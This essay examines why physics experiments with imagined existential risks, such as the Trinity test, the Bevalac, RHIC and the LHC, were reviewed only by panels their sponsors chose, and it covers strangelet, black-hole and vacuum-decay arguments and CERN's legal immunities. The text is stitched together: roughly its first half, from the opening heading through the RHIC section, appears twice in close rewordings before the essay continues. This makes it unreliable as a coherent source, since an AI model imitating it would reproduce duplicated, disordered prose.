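# Why Independent Review of Experiments with Existential Risk Was Never Institutionalized

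## The safety reviews physicists held, from the first atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider

Scientists have asked in advance whether a handful of physics experiments might destroy the Earth. The earliest was the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, first switched on in 2008. These are existential-risk experiments, meaning that someone has described a physical route, however unlikely, from the experiment to human extinction.

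None of these experiments did any such harm, and physicists have good reasons to think that none could have. But each time, the sponsor, meaning the laboratory, agency or company that wanted to run the experiment, picked the people who judged its safety. They found no danger, and the experiment went ahead. A new medicine or a commercial nuclear reactor needs approval from an agency that its maker does not control. Nobody created such an agency for experiments whose worst imaginable outcome is the death of everyone, although questions about their safety kept arising for more than half a century.

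There are five common explanations for why independent review was never institutionalized: no regulator had authority over the laboratories, the probabilities looked too small to bother with, only physicists seemed competent to judge, no organized group demanded a review, and scientists feared setting a precedent. Testing these explanations requires a record of what the reviews were, which is hard to understand without some of the physics.

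### What a collider does, and three ways it might go wrong

A collider steers two beams of particles into each other from opposite directions. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), a law professor's study of how American agencies handle the risks of scientific experiments, describes how it runs. Operators strip the electrons from heavy atoms, usually gold, and send the bare nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring until they reach 99.995 percent of the speed of light. Where the beams cross, nuclei collide head-on, reach about 4 trillion degrees Celsius and break up into quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

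One proton collision at the LHC releases only about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, but in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus. All three disaster scenarios start from this unusual concentration of energy.

The first involves strangelets. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, in roughly equal numbers. Nobody has ever observed one. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might absorb each nucleus it touched, convert it and keep growing. The physicists who reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, worked out that four things would have to be true at once:

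- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last at least for a while.
- A collision can make such a lump.
- The lump's stable form carries a negative electric charge.

The last condition, negative charge, matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A negative strangelet would draw nuclei in, while a positive one would repel them and collect electrons, forming an unusual kind of atom. Theory favours the positive kind. According to physicists whom Johnson quotes, if all four conditions held, the Earth would end up as a ball of the same mass with a radius of about 100 metres. This might take years or far longer.

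The second fear is that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity it cannot, because the pull between two elementary particles is far too weak. But some speculative theories give space extra dimensions, and in a few of them gravity becomes strong at LHC energies. CERN's main safety study, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), gave two reasons why such a black hole would vanish at once. First, Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes lose energy as radiation, and that small ones lose it fastest. Physicists broadly accept this, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the effect. Second, and independently of Hawking's calculation, if two quarks can merge into a black hole, the same process can run backwards and turn the hole into quarks again. A black hole would be dangerous only if both arguments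 failed and it then swallowed matter fast enough to do harm.

Vacuum decay, the third scenario, would destroy more than the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. The state we live in may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread outward at the speed of light and change everything it reached.

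### The cosmic-ray argument

The main reply to all three fears is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any machine supplies. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon or some of the stars should have disappeared by now.

Ellis and colleagues quantified this for the LHC. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, most of its energy goes into forward motion, so it needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match a head-on collision between two LHC protons with 7 × 10^12 electronvolts each. Rays at or above that energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of about 5 × 10^-14 per second. Over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years, that amounts to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. About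 10^17 were expected in each of the LHC's two big detectors over their planned lives. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth alone. CERN's old public page, *The safety of the LHC*, put the figure at about a million, but the difference does not affect the reasoning. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, raises the number of equivalent programmes to a billion, and the stars of the visible universe raise it to around 10^31.

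The argument from natural collisions is about as strong for vacuum decay as an argument from observation can be, because a bubble of decayed vacuum formed anywhere within reach would have arrived by now. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that roughly 10^47 comparable heavy-nucleus collisions had occurred in the part of the past from which light could have reached us. RHIC's whole planned programme was to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions.

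For the other two scenarios, the speed of the collision products matters. A collision between equal and opposite beams can leave its products almost at rest, where the Earth's gravity could hold them. A cosmic ray that strikes a stationary target throws its products forward at great speed. A black hole made that way might pass straight through the Earth, in which case the planet's survival would be little evidence that a slow one made in Geneva would be safe.

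Ellis and colleagues closed the gap case by case. A stable black hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun whatever its starting speed, and both have survived. A neutral one would not stop in the Earth, but it would stop in a white dwarf or a neutron star, the dense remains of dead stars. If space-time has five or six dimensions that matter at LHC scales, counting time, such holes would have consumed these stars in a way astronomers could see. If it has seven or more, the holes would grow so slowly that they would not harm the Earth for billions of years.

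For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked to the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface some 10^28 times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a strangelet made by such an impact would be moving, and might break apart when it hit other nuclei. How strongly the Moon's survival indicates safety therefore depends on assumptions about how strangelets form. Critics later disputed both these assumptions and the risk bounds, the highest probabilities of disaster that the evidence allows. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that contrived enough assumptions could defeat any limit based only on observation. They based their confidence on theory and used the Moon as supporting evidence.

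### A yardstick for comparing the reviews

The accelerator reviews all used some version of this physics, while the one before Trinity rested on a separate calculation about heat in air. Nothing that has happened since suggests that any of them got the answer wrong. They can still be compared as procedures. Standing independent review means here a permanent procedure with five marks:

1. The sponsor does not choose the reviewers.
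2. The sponsor does not control the trigger, the event that starts a review.
3. The procedure has a legal basis.
4. The reviewers have the power to delay or forbid the experiment.
5. A change in the experiment brings a fresh look.

The list is this report's own standard for comparison, and no statute or agency uses it. The opposite extreme is the one-off review, in which a sponsor commissions a panel to study the safety of a single experiment and then disbands it.

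### Inside the laboratory: Trinity and the Bevalac

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, were the first to raise and answer the worry that an experiment could threaten human existence. An atomic explosion heats the surrounding air to enormous temperatures. If nitrogen nuclei in that air began to fuse, and released enough heat to make neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction could in principle spread through the whole atmosphere.

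The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a heated region with the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without warming anything. If the loss is larger than the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out. In a 1946 report, excerpted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three of the project's scientists found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists assumed a reaction rate near the top of what was physically plausible. They still ended the report by asking for more work, because there was little experimental evidence.

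That report is dated a year after the test. The wartime calculations behind the decision to go ahead are less well documented, and secrecy ruled out outside reviewers. A scientist from outside the bomb laboratory challenged the safety argument only after the war. In March 1946, before a planned underwater explosion, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. Bridgman worried less about the oceans than that the public might turn on scientists altogether if it learned the safety argument had been flimsy. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

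The next review left little record and is known mainly because one physicist was curious about it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) tells the story of the Bevalac, an accelerator at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where Kapusta had been a graduate student. In 1974 the theorists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter, if compressed enough, might settle into a new, denser state, possibly more stable than ordinary nuclei. The Bevalac was designed to compress nuclei, and at a conference that year someone asked what would happen if the new matter could also grow by absorbing its surroundings. The discussion was short and reached no conclusion.

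Three years later, in November 1977, the physicist A. S. Goldhaber mentioned the exchange at a Berkeley symposium. Bernard Harvey, associate director of the laboratory's Nuclear Science Division, thought it deserved a proper answer and recruited a seven-member committee, which met for a day and a half in January 1978. Lee, who had co-proposed the feared matter, served on it with Harvey and Goldhaber. The other members were Luis Alvarez, a retired member of the laboratory; Miklos Gyulassy, a current one; Arthur Kerman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Kinsey Anderson, who directed Berkeley's space sciences laboratory.

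The committee agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make such matter, and gave two reasons. To grow, the matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, since a positive charge would repel other nuclei. Cosmic rays of similar energy had also been striking the Moon for billions of years without result. Twenty-one years later, the RHIC panel made the same two arguments.

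Only a one-page position paper survives, in a revision dated 14 May 1979. According to Kapusta, the laboratory relied on it when completing the upgrade that let the Bevalac accelerate nuclei as heavy as uranium. Few physicists ever saw the paper. When Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff searched and found no official record of it, and the published transcription comes from a copy that a colleague had kept. Harvey deserves some credit for acting when nobody outside was asking for a review. But without a record of that review, the laboratory could not pass on a procedure, and each later panel had to devise its own.

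### In public: RHIC

By 1999 the worry had spread beyond the laboratory. In March of that year *Scientific American* ran an article on RHIC, the collider Brookhaven was about to start, and readers wrote in. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether anyone was certain that RHIC could not produce a black hole. The magazine put the question to Frank Wilczek, a theorist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He ruled out black holes but raised strangelets, unprompted, as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", adding that a catastrophe was not plausible. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, notes the irony that the strangelet scare began with a physicist's attempt to calm people down. On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran a story headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

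John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, had by then appointed a committee of four: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. His charge, which Jaffe and colleagues quote, was to gather into one report "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. In an interview with a student newspaper that August, which Johnson quotes, Jaffe called the safety question absurd. He said the director faced a dilemma, because ignoring the question would hurt the laboratory's reputation, while appointing a panel would make people think there must be a problem. Bridgman had the same concern in 1946, and it was now the reason for holding a review at all.

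The panel finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine. Its report was detailed and public, a great improvement on the page from Berkeley, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a revised version in 2000. In that version, the members declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable, which left the sponsor to settle the question by switching the machine on.

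The panel also judged that a dangerous strangelet, though immeasurably unlikely anywhere, was more likely at the lower energies of accelerators that had already been running heavy nuclei at Brookhaven and CERN. Its members wrote that the strangelet question "could have been raised" before those programmes began, and that they knew of no earlier detailed study of what a strangelet might do. Because reviews had no fixed trigger, the machines that the experts thought slightly more suspect had started without one, and the review went to a later machine that had attracted letters to a magazine.

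## The safety reviews physicists held, from the first atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider

Before a handful of physics experiments, scientists have asked whether the experiment might destroy the Earth. The earliest was the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva that CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, first switched on in 2008. These are existential-risk experiments, meaning that for each one, someone has described a physical way, however unlikely, that it could cause human extinction.

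None of these experiments did any such harm, and physicists have good reasons for thinking that none could have. But each time, the laboratory, agency or company that wanted to run the experiment picked the people who judged its safety. They found no danger, and the experiment went ahead. A new medicine or a commercial nuclear reactor needs approval from an agency that its maker does not control. Nobody created such an agency for experiments whose worst imaginable outcome is the death of everyone, although questions about their safety kept arising for more than half a century.

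There are five common explanations for why independent review was never institutionalized: no regulator had authority over the laboratories, the probability of catastrophe looked too small to bother with, only physicists seemed competent to judge, no organized group demanded a review, and scientists feared the precedent it would set. Testing these explanations requires knowing what the physicists' own reviews consisted of, which is hard to understand without some of the physics.

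### What a collider does, and three ways it might go wrong

A collider steers two beams of particles into each other from opposite directions. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016), a law professor's study of how American agencies handle such risks, describes how it works. Operators strip the electrons from heavy atoms, usually gold, and accelerate the bare nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring to 99.995 percent of the speed of light. Where the beams cross, nuclei collide head-on, reach about 4 trillion degrees Celsius and break up into quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

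A proton collision at the LHC releases only about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, but it concentrates that energy in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus. All three disaster scenarios start from this concentration of energy.

The first involves strangelets. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, in roughly equal numbers. Nobody has ever observed one. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might absorb each nucleus it touched, convert it and keep growing. The physicists who reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, worked out that four things would have to be true at once:

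- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last at least for a while.
- A collision can make such a lump.
- The lump's stable form carries a negative electric charge.

The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, collect electrons and form an unusual kind of atom, whereas a negative one would attract them. In theory, positive strangelets are more likely. According to physicists whom Johnson quotes, if all four conditions held, the result would be a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres. The process might take years or far longer.

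The second fear is that the LHC could create microscopic black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity it cannot, because the pull between two elementary particles is far too weak. But some speculative theories give space extra dimensions, and in a few of these gravity becomes strong at LHC energies. CERN's main safety study, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice et al., 2008), gave two reasons why such a black hole would vanish at once. First, Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes lose energy as radiation. Physicists broadly accept this, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the effect. Second, even if Hawking was wrong, any process that merges two quarks into a black hole can also run backwards and turn the black hole into quarks again. A black hole would be dangerous only if both arguments failed and it swallowed matter fast enough to do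 harm.

The third scenario, vacuum decay, would destroy more than the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. Its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could create a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would spread outward at the speed of light and change everything it reached.

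### The cosmic-ray argument

The main reply to all three fears is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any machine produces. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the damage.

Ellis and colleagues quantified this for the LHC. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, most of its energy goes into forward motion, so it needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match two LHC protons that meet head-on with 7 × 10^12 electronvolts each. Rays at or above that energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of about 5 × 10^-14 per second. Over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years, that amounts to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. About 10^17 collisions were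 expected in each of the LHC's two big detectors over the planned life of the experiments. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes on this planet alone. (CERN's old public page, *The safety of the LHC*, put the figure at about a million, but the difference doesn't affect the reasoning.) The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface, which raises the number of equivalent programmes to about a billion, and the stars of the visible universe raise it to around 10^31.

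For vacuum decay, the argument is about as strong as an argument from observation can be, because a bubble that formed close enough to reach the Earth would already have done so. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 comparable heavy-nucleus collisions had occurred in the region of the past from which light could have reached the Earth, compared with 2 × 10^11 planned for RHIC's entire programme.

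The argument from cosmic rays is weaker for the other two scenarios. A collision between equal and opposite beams can leave its products almost at rest in the laboratory, while a cosmic ray that strikes a stationary target throws its products forward at great speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, and then the planet's survival would be no evidence about a slow black hole made in Geneva.

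Ellis and colleagues closed the gap by considering charged and neutral black holes separately. A stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun whatever its starting speed, so the survival of both is evidence that such holes are harmless. A neutral one would not stop in the Earth but would stop in a white dwarf or a neutron star, the dense remains of dead stars. If five or six dimensions of space-time, including time, matter at LHC scales, neutral holes would have had effects on these stars that astronomers could detect. If seven or more do, the holes would grow so slowly that they would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

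To assess the danger from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked to the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10^28 times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But a strangelet made by such an impact would be moving and might break apart when it hit other nuclei, so how much reassurance the Moon offers depends on assumptions about how strangelets form. Critics later disputed both the assumptions and the upper limits placed on the probability of disaster. The panel itself conceded that no purely observational limit holds under sufficiently contrived assumptions. It based its confidence on theory and used the Moon as supporting evidence.

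### A yardstick for comparing the reviews

The accelerator reviews all used some version of this physics, and nothing in the record suggests that any of them got the answer wrong. It is still possible to compare them as procedures. Standing independent review means here a permanent procedure with five marks:

1. The sponsor does not choose the reviewers.
2. The sponsor does not control the trigger, the event that starts a review.
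3. The procedure has a legal basis.
4. The reviewers have the power to delay or forbid the experiment.
5. A change in the experiment brings a fresh look.

The list is a standard that was created for this comparison, and no statute or agency uses it. The one-off review is at the other end of the scale. In a one-off review, a sponsor commissions a safety study of a single experiment and then disbands the group that conducted it.

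### Inside the laboratory: Trinity and the Bevalac

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, were the first to raise a worry of this kind and the first to answer it. They worried that the extreme heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction could in principle spread through the whole atmosphere.

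The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a heated region with the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without warming anything. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out. In a 1946 report (reproduced in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*), three of the project's scientists found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed a dangerously high rate. They still ended the report by asking for more work, because there was little experimental evidence.

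That report came a year after the test. The wartime calculations behind the decision to go ahead are less well documented, and secrecy ruled out any outside reviewer. In March 1946, before a planned underwater explosion, an outsider raised the issue. Percy Bridgman, a specialist in high-pressure physics, warned Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to him. He feared less for the oceans than for science, because people might turn on scientists altogether if they learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

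The next review concerned the Bevalac, an accelerator at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. It is known mainly because Kapusta, a physicist who had done graduate research there, was curious about it and described it in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). In 1974 the theorists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter, if compressed enough, might form a new, denser state, possibly more stable than ordinary nuclei. The Bevalac was designed to compress nuclei. At a conference that year, someone asked what would happen if the new matter could also grow by absorbing its surroundings. The discussion was brief and reached no conclusion.

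Three years later, in November 1977, the physicist A. S. Goldhaber mentioned the exchange at a Berkeley symposium. Bernard Harvey, associate director for the laboratory's Nuclear Science Division, thought it deserved a proper answer and recruited a seven-member committee, which met for a day and a half in January 1978. The members were Harvey himself; Lee, who had co-proposed the feared matter; Goldhaber; Luis Alvarez, who had retired from the laboratory; Miklos Gyulassy, who worked there; Arthur Kerman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Kinsey Anderson, who directed Berkeley's space sciences laboratory.

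The committee agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make such matter. To grow, the matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, since a positive charge would repel other nuclei. Cosmic rays of similar energy had also been striking the Moon for billions of years without triggering such growth. Twenty-one years later, the RHIC panel made much the same arguments.

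The review survives only as a one-page position paper, revised on 14 May 1979. According to Kapusta, the laboratory relied on it when completing the upgrade that let the Bevalac accelerate nuclei as heavy as uranium. Few physicists ever saw the paper. When Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff searched but found no official record, and the published transcription comes from a copy supplied by another physicist. Harvey deserves some credit for acting without outside prompting. But with no record in the director's files, the review gave later laboratories no procedure to copy.

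### In public: RHIC

By 1999 the worry had spread beyond physicists. In March, *Scientific American* ran an article on RHIC, the collider Brookhaven was about to start. Among the readers who wrote in was Walter Wagner, who asked whether RHIC was certain to fall short of the energy needed to make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theorist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied in the magazine. He ruled out black holes but raised strangelets, unprompted, as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", adding that a catastrophe from them was not plausible either. As Johnson noted in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the strangelet scare ironically began with a physicist's attempt to calm people down. On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran a story titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

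John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, had by then appointed a committee of four: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. Marburger's charge, which Jaffe and colleagues quote, was to reduce to one report "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. Bridgman's concern of 1946 had become the reason for holding a review. In an interview with a student newspaper that August, which Johnson reproduces, Jaffe called the safety question absurd and described the director's dilemma: ignoring it would hurt the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel would make people think there must be a problem.

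The panel finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine. Its report was detailed and public, a great advance on the page from Berkeley, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a revised version in 2000. In that version the members declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable, which left the sponsor to decide by switching the machine on.

The reviewers thought a dangerous strangelet, though immeasurably unlikely anywhere, was more likely at the lower energies of accelerators already running heavy nuclei at Brookhaven and CERN. They wrote that someone could have raised the question before those programmes began, and that they knew of no earlier detailed study of what a strangelet might do. No fixed rule triggered a review, so the newer machine was reviewed after it attracted letters to a magazine, while the older ones, which the reviewers considered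 slightly riskier, had started without one.

One study of RHIC came from people Brookhaven had not chosen. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wrote *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* at CERN, which was planning its own heavy-nucleus collisions. They too judged RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but they also found the flaw in the Moon argument, that fast strangelets could break up. They based their own argument on stars instead. Strangelets made when cosmic rays collide in open space could end up at rest, drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, but astronomers see too few such explosions for strangelets to be a danger. Jaffe and colleagues then relayed an objection that a strangelet might live long enough to do harm on Earth but still decay long before it reached a star.

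Informal outside criticism had improved the analysis twice within months, but Brookhaven was not obliged to act on it. No court weighed the risk in the lawsuits that Wagner filed in 1999 and 2000.

### At CERN: 2003 and 2008

Five years before the LHC was ready, a study group requested by CERN's management published *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). The fourteen-page report concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Only one of the six authors worked at CERN. The others came from institutes in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany.

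As the LHC's start approached, public interest revived and the management commissioned an update. This time four of the five members, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, belonged to CERN's own theory division. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, belonged to an institute in Moscow. None of them took part in the LHC's experiments. Theorists had written a good deal about microscopic black holes since 2003, and Mangano and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had just completed the long technical paper that the update's black-hole chapter relies on. RHIC had also produced years of data on particles that contain strange quarks. The data fitted a simple model of particles forming in a hot gas, which implies that hotter, higher-energy collisions make strangelets less likely, much as ice does not form in hot water.

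The president of the CERN Council then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion on the new report and the black-hole paper, according to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. This step had no parallel at Berkeley or Brookhaven. The Council governs the laboratory, and its members represented the governments of the 20 member states, as CERN explained that September. The committee is a permanent group of outside scientists who advise the Council. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, read the documents and endorsed the reasoning, and the full committee of 20 then approved the conclusion unanimously, the CERN Courier reported. In June 2008 the Council "took note" of the result. Robert Aymar, CERN's director-general, said in a press release that the laboratory had now "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation" it needed.

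This review came closest to a standing procedure, because an existing, permanent committee conducted it at the request of the Council's president rather than the laboratory's management. But the Council, as the project's highest-level sponsor, in effect owns the machine, and its advisers were checking a text that the laboratory's own theorists had written. Still, the 2008 report had broad support outside CERN. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed it, as did German particle physicists. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had complained that the RHIC theorists seemed to aim at reassuring the public, but he called CERN's report excellent.

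French and Swiss regulators reviewed the LHC's beam dump, the block of carbon that absorbs the beam when operators switch it off, according to CERN's current page *Safety of the LHC*. For black holes and strangelets, the page cites physicists and their professional societies but no regulator.

| Review | Who asked for it | Who chose the reviewers | Their power | Marks met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, before July 1945 | Physicists inside the project | The project | Advice | None |
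| Bevalac, 1978–79 | The laboratory's associate director | The same associate director, who also took part | Advice | None |
| RHIC, 1999 | The laboratory's director | The director | Advice | None |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN management | CERN management | Advice | None |
| LHC, 2008 report | CERN management | CERN management | Advice | Fresh look, in part: the evidence had changed, the machine had not |
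| LHC, 2008 committee check | President of the CERN Council | The Scientific Policy Committee, from its own members | Advice to the Council | Choice of reviewers, in part: outside scientists, but the Council's own advisers |

### After the machines started

A one-off review covers an experiment only as it is planned at the time. Marburger's panel assumed that RHIC would collide gold with gold about 2 × 10^11 times over ten years. By early 2016, as Johnson documents, the machine had been running for some fifteen years. Its operators had moved on to copper and uranium nuclei, and upgrades had raised the number of collisions to many times what the original design allowed. Brookhaven had commissioned no new safety assessment. When Johnson and a colleague asked about this in 2014, physicists at the laboratory answered that the programme was safe because the collisions so far had caused no trouble.

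Brookhaven's reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a strangelet could in theory lie inside the Earth for years before its growth became noticeable. Brookhaven may well have been right about the physics anyway, since moving from gold to uranium is a small step and copper is lighter than gold. But nobody outside the laboratory was responsible for confirming that.

In 2011, after the LHC's first runs with heavy nuclei, CERN published an addendum to its 2008 safety report that found the new data bore out the report's reasoning on strangelets. These are still the newest reviews cited on CERN's safety page, where the references carry access dates of May 2026. Because the page is written for the general public, the absence of later reviews is only weak evidence that CERN has done none internally.

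The gap hardly matters for the LHC's later runs. Their energy has stayed below the 7 × 10^12 electronvolts per proton that the 2008 group assumed. The luminosity upgrade now in preparation is meant to produce about ten times as many collisions as the original programme, at about the same energy. The 2008 group calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth over its history had already produced as many comparable collisions as about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. With the upgrade, that figure would fall to about ten thousand.

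The Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, would need a new safety calculation. Design studies have considered proton collisions at a total energy of around 10^14 electronvolts, seven times the LHC's. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider grows with the square of the collision energy, so the comparison would shift from rays of 10^17 electronvolts to rays of about 5 × 10^18. Cosmic rays reach about 10^20 electronvolts, but they are far rarer at these higher energies. In their report on RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that black holes and vacuum decay "ought to be considered" each time a new facility opens up a new energy frontier, as the proposed collider would.

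## No regulator with authority over CERN or the American national laboratories

CERN and the governments that fund it decide whether anyone makes a new safety calculation for the Future Circular Collider, because no outside agency has clear authority to demand one. This is the first of the five explanations for why independent review never took hold. Standing independent review needs a legal basis and the power to delay an experiment. Without jurisdiction over the laboratory, a reviewer can have neither, and critics can petition only the sponsor.

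Testing this explanation requires asking who could lawfully have ordered a review of the LHC or RHIC, and the answer differs considerably between the two colliders.

### CERN's immunity from national authorities

European states created CERN by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), and govern it jointly through a Council in which each member state has one vote. The treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government and commits member states not to try to influence them. It leaves the details of the laboratory's legal protection to separate agreements, including one with each country that hosts it.

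Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), no Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. The agreement also makes CERN immune from every form of legal action unless its Council, or someone the Council has authorised, waives that immunity. France granted similar terms when the site spread across the border, and revised them in 1972. According to Taittinger's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972), the revised agreement protects CERN's underground installations as well as its buildings, and lets CERN issue internal regulations that apply across its whole site.

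Immunities of this kind are normal for international organisations. CERN (2016) says they are meant to keep the laboratory independent and prevent any single member state from influencing it directly. The Swiss agreement came two years before CERN's first accelerator started up, so avoiding questions about black holes cannot have been its purpose.

CERN's immunities may not displace national law as completely as its staff have sometimes suggested. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy 2007), a set of slides by a member of CERN's accelerator safety unit, states flatly that national laws do not apply there. According to Taittinger, however, France and Switzerland agreed in 1965 that each would apply its own laws on its own part of the site. The disagreement does not make much practical difference, because even if a French or Swiss safety law is valid on CERN's land, officials cannot enter to enforce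 it and courts cannot hear a case about it unless CERN consents.

Switzerland's agreement with CERN preserves its right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for its own security, provided that it contacts CERN as soon as circumstances permit to agree on how to protect the laboratory's interests. The French agreement has a similar clause. These clauses would presumably cover a threat to the country's existence, so in 2008 either government could lawfully have intervened if it had believed the critics. But the clauses do not oblige anyone to look for a danger, and they name no reviewer and set no procedure. A government would have had to be convinced in some other way before it used them. The same agreements also free both countries from international responsibility for anything CERN does, which removes one of the ordinary reasons for a state to police a hazardous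 activity on its soil.

### What the French and Swiss inspectors may examine

CERN does face extensive outside scrutiny for radiation and ordinary accidents. A convention signed with France in July 2000 governed the safety of the installations connected with the LHC before it started. According to Roy, the French nuclear safety authority (ASN) asked a technical institute to analyse CERN's safety documents, which covered access to the machine, radiation protection and the environment. They included an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The examination lasted more than two years, with about 300 pages of questions and answers exchanged by fax. The institute made no formal recommendations, which Roy calls a first.

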